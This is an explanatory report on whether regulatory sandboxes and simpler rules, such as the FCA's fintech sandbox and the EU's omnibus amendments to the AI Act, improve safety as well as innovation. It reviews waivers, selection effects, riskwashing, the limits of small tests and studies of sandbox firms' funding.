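# Do Regulatory Sandboxes and Simpler Rules Make AI Safer While Helping Innovation?

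## What regulatory sandboxes and simplification are

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a firm develops or tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with advice and sometimes relief from rules. Simplification means changing the rules themselves to lower the cost of complying with them. Governments are now applying both to artificial intelligence (AI), hoping to make it easier for firms to build and sell new products while keeping the public as well protected as before. Most research has focused on the benefits to firms, and the effects on public protection are much harder to judge. Products may become safer and firms may comply better, or regulators may just monitor less, and the evidence is easy to misread unless these outcomes are carefully defined.

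### The FCA's scheme and its spread

The modern sandbox began in British finance. In 2014 the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to review financial technology, and the adviser recommended a sandbox. The UK Government's *Science advice driving innovation* (2025) recounts that the March 2015 Budget gave the job to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. Later that year the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) proposed a "safe space" in which businesses could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The FCA opened the scheme to applicants in 2016.

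The FCA illustrated the idea with automated investment advice. A firm would offer its advice program to a limited number of consumers, and a human financial adviser would review each recommendation before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how people use the program and how its algorithm compares with human judgement, and the adviser could protect consumers from bad recommendations.

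Other countries copied the scheme quickly. In *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), the World Bank counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, with test periods from two weeks to two years. More than half of them dated from 2018 and 2019, according to the World Bank's *Four years and counting*. Markellos, Ennis and colleagues (2024) later found 199 sandboxes in 92 countries, in energy, telecommunications and health as well as finance, although a quarter of them were in the United States, Singapore and the UK. However, the World Bank noted that France and Germany had preferred other tools for fintech, and that Singapore, an early adopter, treated the sandbox as a last resort.

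Engineers use "sandbox" for something else, an isolated computer environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it.

### What a firm receives

The term "regulatory sandbox" covers schemes with quite different legal effects. *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a UK Government pamphlet on its planned Regulating for Growth Bill, defines a sandbox as a supervised environment with certain requirements "temporarily modified", and distinguishes this from an advisory sandbox, which only offers guidance within existing rules. By contrast, the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page tells applicants that its scheme "is not regulatory exempt". It therefore helps to ask whether a given sandbox offers advice, reassurance about enforcement, a waiver, or permission for a limited live test.

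The FCA can give firms advice of different strengths without changing its rules. "Signposting" points a firm to existing rules and guidance without tailoring them to its case. An informal steer is a view on a product at an early stage, which the firm follows at its own risk because the FCA reserves the right to change its mind. Individual guidance explains how the FCA would interpret a rule for one test. In its 2015 plans, the FCA promised not to act against a firm that followed such guidance.

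Comfort from enforcement is a regulator's statement that an inadvertent breach during supervised work will not immediately lead to enforcement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, includes such a statement in the letter that admits firms to its sandbox. If a participant breaks the law by accident while developing or testing its product, the ICO will first talk to the firm to establish the facts. It expects enforcement to be unlikely if the firm had tried to identify and reduce risks, reported the breach immediately, followed the ICO's advice, stopped the data processing and dealt with the ICO's concerns promptly. Data-protection law still applies in full, other authorities remain free to act, and the ICO is more likely to take action if it finds that a firm withheld relevant information. The FCA's "no enforcement action" letter is firmer.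 It rules out disciplinary action by the FCA for the length of the test but does not affect the firm's liability to its customers.

A waiver goes further than comfort. It formally and temporarily releases a firm from a named legal duty, so conduct that would otherwise break the rule is lawful while the waiver lasts. The FCA can waive or modify its own rules if it is satisfied, among other things, that complying would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, but it cannot waive national or international law. The planned British bill would loosen that limit by letting the government temporarily modify or disapply legislation. The government's intended uses include an "AI Growth Lab" that would bring several regulators together to test AI products. The difference between comfort and a waiver could be considerable for a customer who is harmed, because a firm given only comfort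 still has the duty and may have to answer for breaching it, while under a waiver the customer may have no breach of that rule to complain about.

Financial firms generally need authorisation before they carry on regulated business, so a start-up would otherwise have to meet requirements designed for a full-scale company before it could lawfully try its product on a handful of real customers. The FCA addresses this with restricted authorisation, which is a limited licence rather than a waiver. It covers only the agreed test, with requirements in proportion, and the firm applies to have the restrictions lifted when it wants to launch fully.

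One firm may receive several of these things at once, and published accounts of sandboxes do not always separate them. This makes the evidence hard to weigh, because good results from a scheme that only gives advice are very little evidence about the effects of suspending a rule, and a scandal under a waiver is not evidence against giving advice.

### What simplification changes

A sandbox affects a few chosen firms, for a time, while a regulator watches them. Simplification changes the law for everyone it covers and brings no extra supervision with it. Since 2025 the EU has pursued it through omnibus laws, each of which amends several existing laws at once. The one for AI is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Many of its changes concern high-risk AI systems, those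 that the Act puts under its strictest product duties, either because of their use or because they are a safety part of a regulated product. Simplification comes in four kinds, and this one law has examples of them all:

- Clarifying: the law now spells out what a "safety function" is, so that a manufacturer can tell whether an AI component counts as a safety component.
- Merging duplicates: an organisation that has already assessed a system's data-protection risks may reuse parts of that work in the fundamental-rights assessment that the AI Act requires.
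- Narrowing coverage: a product that needs outside certification only because of, say, radio interference with no bearing on health or safety no longer becomes high-risk on that ground.
- Postponing: the main duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

These kinds of simplification can overlap. The new wording on safety components is officially a clarification, but legislators said they changed it because the old definition risked stretching the high-risk class too far. The change presumably narrows the class too, by leaving some systems out. The distinction matters because narrowing a duty may release a firm from it, while clarifying it does not.

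A sandbox can also lead to simplification. Under the British plan, if a test shows that a modified rule is safe and effective, the government can make the modification permanent for the whole country. A waiver for a few firms would then become a simpler rule for all firms, without evidence on any effects the regulator had failed to measure during the test.

### Four outcomes that need separating

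People who say a sandbox or a simpler law "works" may be referring to any of four outcomes, including innovation and compliance. Innovation covers what firms achieve commercially and technically, such as raising money, launching products, obtaining patents and staying in business. Compliance is the extent to which firms do what the law requires. It can be a misleading measure, especially for simplification, because a law with fewer requirements will produce fewer violations even if no firm changes its behavior.

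Safety learning is knowledge about how a product fails or causes harm that reaches the regulator or other firms and changes what they do. A regulator can hold many useful meetings with start-ups without any safety learning if neither it nor anyone else changes its practice as a result. Knowledge can also stay with the participating firm. Under the ICO's terms, a firm needs written permission to share the ICO's feedback with outsiders, so other firms depend largely on the exit report, in which the regulator records what it did and learned in the project.

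Harm to users means that people affected by an AI system lose money, are injured, have their private data exposed, or are wrongly refused a loan or benefit.

Innovation can improve while harm goes unmeasured, mainly because harm is harder to record. Investment and patents are recorded whether or not a regulator is looking. Harm is recorded only if the victim notices it, connects it with the product and tells somebody, which may happen long after a test has ended. Regulators have tended to count what is easy to count. When South Korea evaluated its financial sandbox in 2019, it reported 225 new jobs at 23 firms, about 120 billion won of investment and seven firms that had expanded abroad or were in talks to do so. The World Bank's sample list of ten indicators for running a sandbox includes applicants, completed tests, time to market and firms that attracted investment, but no count of complaints,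 losses or breaches. The World Bank did warn that such figures do not give a complete picture, and elsewhere in the same guide it advised regulators to use customers' complaints and claims. That advice is sound, but researchers can study these data only if regulators collect them.

Live tests are also small, which protects participants well enough but makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in a thousand, and a firm tests it on 200 people. The chance that none of them is harmed is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. If the product then went on sale to a million people, about a thousand would be harmed.

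The same rule change can also improve one outcome and worsen the other. If a regulator relaxes a rule that obliges a firm to compensate its customers, the firm saves money and becomes more attractive to investors because its customers now bear some of the risk. A study of funding would record this as a success. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen reviews ten years of fintech schemes and objects that studies of funding and patents don't show whether the new products benefit anyone besides the firms that make them. She points out that three of the FCA's four original aims mostly served the innovators. The fourth was to build in consumer safeguards, and the FCA judged its success partly on having designed safeguards with firms, which doesn't show that fewer people were harmed.

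### Selection effects and natural experiments

Even when researchers measure an outcome, they have to ask whether the scheme caused it. In the first year of the FCA's sandbox, 146 firms applied and 41 went on to testing. The FCA had planned to choose firms partly on whether they had a genuinely new product and had already put resources into understanding the rules and reducing the risks. Such firms would probably have done better than the rest without any help. A selection effect is a difference in results that arises because stronger firms were chosen, not because the scheme helped them. It can distort findings on safety as much as findings on money, since a scheme that admits only careful firms will see few accidents.

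Investors may also treat admission to a sandbox as official approval. Entry would then cause a firm to raise more money without making its product any better or safer. The ICO forbids participants from suggesting that it endorses them, presumably for this reason.

Admitting firms by lottery would be the cleanest way to deal with selection, but sandboxes choose participants on merit. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, a rule change or staggered start that they did not choose and that lets them compare affected with unaffected cases. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses the different times at which British firms entered the sandbox to compare them with similar firms that stayed outside, and finds that entrants raised about 15 per cent more capital. For example, if funding had risen by 30 per cent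 among entrants and by 20 per cent among comparable firms over the same months, the estimated effect of entry would be ten percentage points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that influenced all the firms equally, such as a boom in venture capital, but not the effect of the regulator's choice of firms. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that funding in the two groups followed the same trend before entry.

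Simplification also creates natural experiments, because new rules start on a fixed date or apply only to firms of a certain size. The AI Act may provide one, since its high-risk requirements will apply to systems such as recruitment software eight months before they apply to AI built into products such as medical devices. The comparison would be rough, though, because the two groups differ so much.

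Every EU member state must have at least one national AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards among the reasons for the delay. Only one of those standards had been published by then.

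## How sandboxes and simpler rules could raise or lower safety

The EU requires its member states to set up AI sandboxes, though there is little evidence yet of how they affect safety. It is relying on the theory that regulators will learn from them. The AI Act lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of its sandboxes, and the resulting reports must contain lessons and, where relevant, recommendations for changing the Act (*Testbed Europe*, EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). Legal scholars have debated this theory for years in relation to fintech sandboxes, and much of their disagreement is about whether relief from rules adds anything to the advice and observation that come with it.

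### Learning before launch

A regulator that finds a fault in an established product has to consider all the customers and employees who depend on the firm. During a small test, it can ask for a redesign with little harm to anyone. The legal scholars Zetzsche et al. (2018) argue that a sandbox lets regulators learn before major risks appear, partly because entrepreneurs in it can discuss problems openly without fearing for their firm's licence, whereas a firm outside it may keep an error to itself. Allen, a critic of sandboxes, quotes the law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe making a similar case for AI. Ringe adds that a regulator can adjust a sandbox quickly, while the EU would find it extremely difficult to overhaul the AI Act, which it proposed before ChatGPT existed.

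Firms can learn too. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A start-up that learns this while still designing a recruitment program can plan its database accordingly. If it finds out a month before launch, it may have to rebuild the program, or be tempted to add inadequate logging.

Allen replies that sandboxes show regulators an unrepresentative group of firms. Because entry is voluntary, regulators learn nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply from the start, or about firms that insist the law does not cover them. The second gap seems more serious, since some of those firms are presumably the least careful in the market. Allen also doubts that regulators have to relax anything in order to learn. She cites a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could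 settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test. Buckley, Arner and two colleagues, three of whom also wrote the more hopeful 2018 article, go further in *Building FinTech Ecosystems* (2020). They argue that innovation hubs, where firms can ask a regulator for guidance, provide all the benefits usually credited to sandboxes and avoid most of the drawbacks.

These objections are persuasive about questions of law, which an official can often answer from a description of the product, but weaker about how people behave. Unless some people use a program, it is hard to find out whether they will check its advice or simply follow it. The learning argument therefore supports regulatory advice and supervised tests, but it supports waiving a rule only where that rule prevents the test.

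### Cheaper compliance

The main argument that simpler rules improve safety is that they make compliance cheaper. A firm may ignore an expensive duty, or comply only on paper, if it thinks anyone is unlikely to check. If the duty becomes cheaper, more firms should comply, but safety also depends on how much harm the duty prevents at each firm that follows it.

Suppose 40 out of 100 firms comply with a full duty, and a lighter version prevents 70 per cent as much harm per complying firm. At least 58 firms must follow the lighter version before the public is better protected, because 0.7 × 57 is slightly less than 40. If 50 firms comply, compliance has risen but protection has fallen by an eighth. Clarifying a duty or merging duplicate duties should work better than narrowing a duty, since it lowers compliance costs while keeping most of the protection. Postponing a duty removes its protection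 for a time, and can only help if firms or regulators use that time to prepare.

Allen warns that when a government relaxes rules for innovators, it signals that it will put their innovation ahead of enforcement, which may discourage start-ups from designing for full compliance. Firms that expect another postponement of the rules have a similar reason to delay compliance.

Supporters answer that strict rules can also do harm. Brian Knight of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, writes that sandboxes "aren't lawless wastelands" and that doing nothing also carries a risk, especially for people poorly served by existing services. For example, someone turned away by every bank may be safer with an imperfect but supervised lender than with a loan shark. The argument is fair, but its strength for each product depends on what people would otherwise use.

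### When the regulator wants the firm to succeed

A regulator that has chosen a firm for its sandbox has some stake in the firm's success, and Allen fears that it may become a "cheerleader". This can happen without corruption. Officials who get most of their information from the industry may come to share its view of what is risky, a process scholars call cognitive capture. The danger is greater when the product is technically complex and officials cannot easily challenge what the firm tells them, as will often be the case with AI.

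Allen's main example is the legal scholar Douglas Sarro's research on crypto-trading platforms in Canadian sandboxes. The platforms still could not comply with securities law when their time in the sandbox ran out, and the regulators extended their relief from the rules rather than effectively close them. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one from traditional finance, or after it had caused harm serious enough to attract public attention. That is a poor record for a scheme meant to catch problems early. Crypto may be an extreme case, though, because Allen thinks these businesses profit mainly from avoiding the rules that others follow, so they had more trouble than most in reaching full compliance.

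Zetzsche et al. would respond with better design, including entry and exit criteria that the regulator sets in advance, withdrawal of the privilege once risks exceed benefits, and prompt publication of the relief each firm receives. According to Knight and Mitchell's *The Sandbox Paradox*, sandboxes generally also provide for compensation and require firms to share information with the regulator. These conditions make favouritism easier to spot but do less about cognitive capture, because a captured official sincerely believes the product is safe and would publish that belief in good faith.

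### Choosing the most lenient authority

Firms that can choose where to test may pick the authority that demands least, and authorities that want their business may respond by demanding less. Allen (2019), in *Sandbox Boundaries*, predicted that this race to the bottom would push sandboxes towards deregulation. She also expected rival authorities to keep what they learned to themselves, which would undermine the best justification for sandboxes.

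Her own example shows the limits of the race to the bottom. Arizona opened the first American state sandbox in 2018, and only six firms had used it by mid-2019. Her later article reports that by 2025 it had one current participant and 13 past ones. Admission gave a firm access only to Arizona's residents. Founders also want to live where they can hire skilled staff, and customers are reluctant to buy financial products from a firm they do not trust. Zetzsche et al. thought a race to the bottom was possible but less likely than a beneficial outcome. However, they noticed a drift towards longer test periods and said that a substantial lowering of conditions might change their minds.

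Arizona is a poor guide to the EU, where a licence from one country's financial regulator can give a firm access to the whole single market. That makes leniency worth far more to a firm, and national authorities in the EU are uneven. *Regulating Fintech in the EU* (2020) proposes that member states run the sandboxes while EU institutions endorse, support and monitor them. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes, but the proposal is non-binding (Divissenko, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). It might make lenient conditions easier to compare, but it could not forbid them.

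### Riskwashing

A firm may also cite its time in a sandbox as evidence that its product is safe. Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call the regulator's part in this "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes a product by making it seem less risky through activities that only superficially or narrowly resemble a real risk assessment.

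Brown and Piroska trace the problem to three features of the FCA's sandbox. A test on a limited number of selected consumers cannot show how a product would affect the whole financial system. The dialogue between firm and regulator is opaque to outsiders, which makes it easy to disclose risks selectively. The officials who help shape the product's safeguards also review the results, so their review is not independent.

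Riskwashing could happen this way, but there is little evidence that it has done damage. The researchers relied on the FCA's publications and secondary accounts because its sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. They did not measure whether anyone trusted a product more because it had been tested in the sandbox. Zetzsche et al. suggest the opposite effect, that customers may avoid sandbox firms because these firms are not fully regulated. Both effects could occur in different groups, since investors probably follow sandbox admissions more closely than ordinary customers do.

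A sandbox can make AI less safe if it leads anyone to take less care. For example, a hospital might skip its own checks because a regulator has already looked at the product. The ICO bans firms from claiming its endorsement, but a firm can still truthfully say that it took part and let buyers wrongly infer approval. An exit report that lists what the test did not examine would probably help more. Brown and Piroska would go further and give more bodies the power to block a product.

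### Waivers and lawsuits

A waiver may move risk onto users even when the test goes smoothly. Zetzsche et al. list the duties that Ontario's securities regulator has relaxed, on condition that certain investors use only certain services. These include the duties to check that an investment suits the customer and to issue a prospectus, which describes the investment and its risks. The investor then has to do work the firm would otherwise have done. Singapore is willing to relax its capital requirements, but not its rules on customers' money, customers' confidential information or the honesty of managers. This division seems sensible, although a firm with less capital has less money to pay claims.

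One reply is to make firms compensate users. The FCA may require a firm to cover customers' losses during a test. A more ambitious argument is that lawsuits can replace approval rules generally. Under an approval rule, a firm must show that a product is safe before selling it, while liability makes the firm pay for harm afterwards. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to take care, and it usually knows its product better than any regulator. On this view, a government can drop the approval step without making anyone less safe, as long as injured people can still sue.

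The threat of lawsuits makes firms careful only if people notice the harm, can show that the product caused it, and have lost enough to make suing worthwhile. The firm must also be able to pay. A start-up with £1 million in assets cannot lose more than £1 million, so an accident that does £20 million of damage costs it no more than one that does £1 million, and it will take too little care to prevent the larger one. This matters for sandboxes because they attract young firms. Buckley and colleagues found that 17 of 63 recently founded firms from the first four cohorts of the FCA's sandbox were no longer operating. Compulsory insurance would solve part of the problem. Natural experiments can test how well lawsuits make up for simpler rules in practice.

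The argument also fails if the waiver covers lawsuits, because it then removes both the rule and the lawsuits that would substitute for it. *Sandbox Boundaries* reports that a sandbox policy issued by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in December 2018, unlike the FCA's letters, purported to protect firms from private lawsuits as well as from federal and state enforcement. Trade associations could also apply, so the relief might have reached far more firms than an ordinary sandbox does. Twenty-two state attorneys general objected that the bureau lacked the power to grant this immunity.

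### What a test on 1,000 people can show

Small tests can miss rare harm, and a short calculation shows how much harm a clean result leaves possible. Suppose that 1,000 people use a product in a sandbox and none of them comes to harm. Let *p* be the true chance that the product harms a given user, and assume that one user's harm does not affect another's chances. The probability that all 1,000 people escape harm is (1 − *p*)^1000. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

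(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05

1000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/1000

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the general result the rule of three. If nothing goes wrong among *n* users, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A test on 1,000 people that finds no harm is therefore compatible with a true rate of 3 in 1,000. This is an upper limit rather than a best guess, as the true rate may be zero.

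The same formula gives the chance that a test will reveal a harm of known frequency. If the product harms 1 user in 10,000, the chance of at least one case among 1,000 users is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 per cent.

| True rate of harm | Chance of at least one case among 1,000 users | Users needed for a 95% chance of seeing a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
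| 1 in 10,000 | about 10% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 |

Real tests often do worse than this. Hong Kong's scheme allows banks to test on their own staff or on selected customers, who may cope with a confusing product better than the public would. A single event, such as a market crash or a faulty software update, can also harm many users at once. For that kind of harm, a test of 1,000 people over a few months without such an event is closer to one observation than to 1,000. If each use carries its own small risk, however, 1,000 people who use the product 30 times each provide 30,000 trials. Repetition does not help if the product fails only for a rare type of person, such as someone with an unusual medical condition.

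A small test can still find certain failures well. Frequent errors appear quickly, as the first row of the table shows. So do design faults that affect everyone, such as a loan application that gives people no way to contest a refusal, because the first user will encounter them. An official can spot a misreading of the law by looking at the design, before anyone uses the product. Catching these failures is useful, since a young firm's product may have many of them. But a regulator should not treat a clean test as proof of safety and then relax post-market surveillance, the duty to watch how a product performs after sale, because rare harm is likely to appear only at that stage.

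### Telling the two accounts apart

The most direct evidence would come from comparing the rate of harm after launch among users of products from firms that completed a sandbox with the rate among users of similar products whose makers never entered one. If ordinary products harmed 1 user in 1,000 and the sandbox firms' products harmed half as many, a study would need roughly 47,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Researchers would therefore have to pool many products. Both groups would also need the same system for reporting harm, because firms under supervision may report more of it.

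Regulators' conduct is easier to observe. If sandboxes and simpler rules raise safety, there should be tests that a regulator stopped or altered for safety reasons, and published findings that led other firms to change their products. If they lower safety, regulatory relief should tend to outlast the tests, rules should loosen without any record of harm to justify the change, and firms should concentrate where requirements are lightest. Surveys could show whether customers and business buyers trust sandbox products more than the tests warrant. A sandbox that records many faults may look worse than one that records none, even though sandboxes are meant to find faults.

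After rules are simplified, violations would be expected to fall whether firms became safer or the law simply required less of them. To tell which had happened, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of firms before and after the change and check the same practices each time, including those the law no longer requires. Someone would also have to keep counting harm from products the new law leaves out.

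## Statistical and interview studies of fintech sandboxes

The statistical studies of fintech sandboxes measure whether taking part helps a firm raise money, grow and survive. Researchers have not yet compared how often sandbox firms' products harm customers with how often similar products from other firms do. The studies still matter because regulators cite them as proof that sandboxes work and because they show how investors react when a regulator admits a firm.

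### Funding after entry

The strongest study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, appeared in the *Review of Finance* in 2024. Its method is easiest to follow in an earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020). The FCA admitted its first five cohorts on different dates between November 2016 and April 2019, so for most of that period some firms had entered the sandbox while others had not yet done so. Comparing these two groups is fairer than comparing accepted firms with rejected ones, because both groups eventually passed the FCA's selection.

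The economists looked up the accepted firms in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. They removed large companies and firms with missing details, then recorded how much each of the remaining 56 firms had raised in every quarter from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019. They then ran a regression with fixed effects, which essentially subtracts each firm's own average and the average for all firms in the same quarter, so a general boom in fintech funding does not count as an effect of entry.

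The economists also checked the year before entry and found no sign that firms about to enter were already pulling ahead.

After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15 per cent more capital. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, or about half the average of 6.1 per cent. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* report now cites both figures as evidence of success.

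The economists also tried a different comparison group. They took a random sample of about 1,400 fintech firms and matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 that had never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, stage of business and the sex of the chief executive. The estimated effect of entry was again about 15 per cent. They also compared investments made by the same investor in the same quarter, in case a tax break had put more money into fintech generally, and the effect remained.

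The direction of the result therefore looks fairly secure, but the size is harder to interpret. If firms raise money 50 per cent more often and their deals do not shrink, the total they raise should grow by about 50 per cent, not 15 per cent. Part of the explanation may be that the economists measured capital as the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, because firms raise nothing in most quarters and zero has no logarithm. The estimated effect then depends on the unit of money. Suppose a firm raises $1 million in 6 per cent of quarters before entry and in 9 per cent afterwards. The average of the logarithm rises by 0.03 × ln(1,000,001), or about 0.41, if capital is counted in dollars, but by 0.03 × ln 2, or about 0.02, if it is counted in millions. These look like gains of 41 per cent and 2 per cent, although the firm's expected funding has risen by 50 per cent in both cases. The economists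 also ran a model that avoids this problem and found a positive effect of similar size, but 15 per cent is still best taken as a rough figure.

A more serious problem is that firms chose when to apply. The FCA required applicants to be ready to test, and a firm whose product is ready for customers is probably also easier to finance, so it might have found investors at about that time even without the sandbox. Checking for earlier differences in funding does not rule this out, because a firm can finish a product without raising money first.

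### What investors were responding to

The economists argue that entry helped by giving investors information about the firm and by reducing the cost of dealing with regulation. Firms less than five years old, which investors know least about, gained most, and older firms gained little. The effect was about twice as large for venture capital as for other deals. After entry, the number of first-time investors in a deal rose by about 30 per cent, and the share of American investors also rose. The rise for foreign investors as a whole was not statistically significant.

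There is less evidence on regulatory costs. Firms whose chief executive had a legal background gained less from entering a sandbox, presumably because they needed the free guidance from an FCA case officer less. This fits the argument of Buckley and colleagues that advice is the valuable part of a sandbox, since a chief executive with legal training would benefit as much as anyone else from a waiver.

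The timing of the funding matters most for safety. Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, and the effect was strongest in the first two quarters and faded after about two years. Tests ran for six months, so much of the extra money must have arrived before firms finished testing. Investors seem to have rewarded admission rather than a good result. The economists treat this as useful certification, since the FCA had examined the firm. But at that stage the FCA had examined only an application and a test plan, so investors who took admission as a sign that the product was safe would have been trusting it too early.

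The published version adds that entering the sandbox improved firms' survival and led to more patents. Like funding, these are gains for the firms and are little evidence of how their customers fared.

### A second study finds no gain after entry

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They asked separately whether sandbox firms do better than similar firms outside the sandbox and whether they do better than before they entered. They paired each sandbox firm with a high-growth start-up founded in the same industry and year, and followed the pairs for up to three years before and after entry.

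The sandbox firms were stronger than the matched firms, but they had been stronger before they entered. They had 22 employees on average, against 11 at the matched firms, and raised money in 17 per cent of quarters, against 13 per cent. They raised money in 20 per cent of quarters before entry and 16 per cent after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers allowed for industry and date. Assets, liabilities and staff numbers did not clearly grow after entry either. The researchers concluded that the sandbox mainly picked better firms. They then repeated the analysis on sandbox firms alone, comparing early entrants with late ones much as Cornelli and colleagues had done, and still found no gain.

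They did find that other firms may have benefited. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of that industry's existing start-ups raised money a year later. The researchers suggest imitation as one reason. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves after short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms knew that the regulator was likely to accept the same approach.

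This evidence is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests, because the results were clear in only a few of the quarters examined, which ran from a year before entry to a year after it. If the effect is real, its implications for safety are uncertain. Imitators may learn about safety by copying a safeguard that the FCA has approved, but they also enter the market without a supervised test of their own.

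### Why the two studies disagree

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main funding analysis | 56 | 38 |
| Main comparison | Firms that entered later | 38 matched high-growth start-ups |
| Period | 2014 to mid-2019 | Up to three years before and after entry |
| Share of quarters in which sandbox firms raised money | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Change in that share after entry | +3.1 points | −1.4 points, not statistically significant |

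The studies disagree less than they appear to. Hellmann and colleagues compared 38 pairs of firms, too few to measure the change precisely, so their result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. That range includes the 3.1-point rise in the other study but not a 50% rise, which would be nearly 10 points for the firms in this sample.

The length of the follow-up probably matters as well. If entering a sandbox brings a firm a burst of funding that ends within two years, an average over three years will make the burst look small. Cornelli and colleagues covered a shorter period after entry, so they were more likely to detect it.

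Hellmann and colleagues point to the way Cornelli and colleagues set up their regression, which lets the effect of entering the sandbox vary with the firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. The main estimate in such a regression describes a firm for which all these variables equal zero, unless the researchers first measure them relative to their averages. Here that would be a brand-new firm outside London with a female chief executive. Since young firms gained most, the estimate could be larger than the effect on a typical participant.

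Together, the two studies most plausibly show that admission brought some firms money sooner, and that most of the lasting difference between sandbox firms and others existed before admission.

Studies that compare countries do not settle the matter. Allen mentions one by Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo, which covered nine countries and found that sandboxes increased venture investment in fintech. Nine countries is a small sample, and a government is more likely to open a sandbox when its fintech industry is already attracting attention, so investment might have grown anyway. The FCA study can at least compare firms in the same country and quarter.

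### The 80 per cent and the 57 per cent

A popular statistic on firm survival can make the effect of selection look like a large benefit from the sandbox. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), an evaluation of all its support for innovators, reported that about 80 per cent of firms that had successfully tested in the sandbox were still operating. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox*, a profile by a British organisation that promotes growing companies, compares this with 57 per cent of firms that had applied unsuccessfully, a gap of 23 percentage points.

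Even if the sandbox did nothing for survival, the FCA could have produced the whole gap by recognising strong firms fairly well, which it was trying to do. For example, strong applicants might have a 90 per cent chance of still operating at the time of the count, and weak ones a 40 per cent chance. If 80 of every 100 accepted firms are strong, 72 strong firms and 8 weak ones survive, for a total of 80. If 34 of every 100 rejected firms are strong, about 31 strong firms and 26 weak ones survive, for a total of 57.

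The two percentages may not describe comparable groups. The ScaleUp Institute applies the 80 per cent to firms that "successfully applied", whereas the FCA applied it to firms that successfully tested. The FCA accepted 50 firms in the first two cohorts, but nine never tested, some because they could not find the partners they needed. If 80 per cent of the other 41 survived, and the nine survived at the same rate as rejected applicants, the survival rate for all accepted firms would be about 76 per cent.

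A count by the news site AltFi could be misread in a similar way. eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* reports AltFi's finding that 22 per cent of participants had closed, and contrasts it with the 60 per cent of new British businesses that fail within three years. But the 60 per cent includes every kind of small business, few of which had to convince a regulator that they were ready to test. The sandbox firms had also had different amounts of time to fail. Nine of the 24 firms in the second cohort had closed, compared with five of the 29 in the fourth, which entered a year later.

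Selection may matter more in future, because the sandbox has become harder to enter. The FCA accepted 27 per cent of applications up to the end of 2023. In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 out of 142 (about 10 per cent), although some applicants were probably still waiting for a decision (FCA, 2026).

### The FCA's early account and its safeguards

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first year, and it is most useful as a record of how the FCA protected customers during tests. Every firm had to prepare an exit plan, so that it could stop the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. The FCA then added safeguards to suit the product:

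- Firms that sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing.
- A firm that promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days, or else lend the customer 95 per cent of its value without interest, had to hold extra capital in case it had to make those loans.
- Most firms offering automated financial advice had to accept the adviser's check that the FCA had proposed in 2015. In one test customers received their report immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

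These safeguards address specific ways a product could fail, and they seem well chosen. The last one let the firm test its program on real customers without its mistakes harming them. But because of that safeguard, even a test that finds no problems is weak evidence of how the program would perform without the adviser.

The FCA learned about some risks from the tests, such as the volatile prices and uncertain completion times of digital-currency transfers. It published these findings, so other firms could use them. About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort changed their business model substantially before launch, but the FCA did not report how often safety was the reason.

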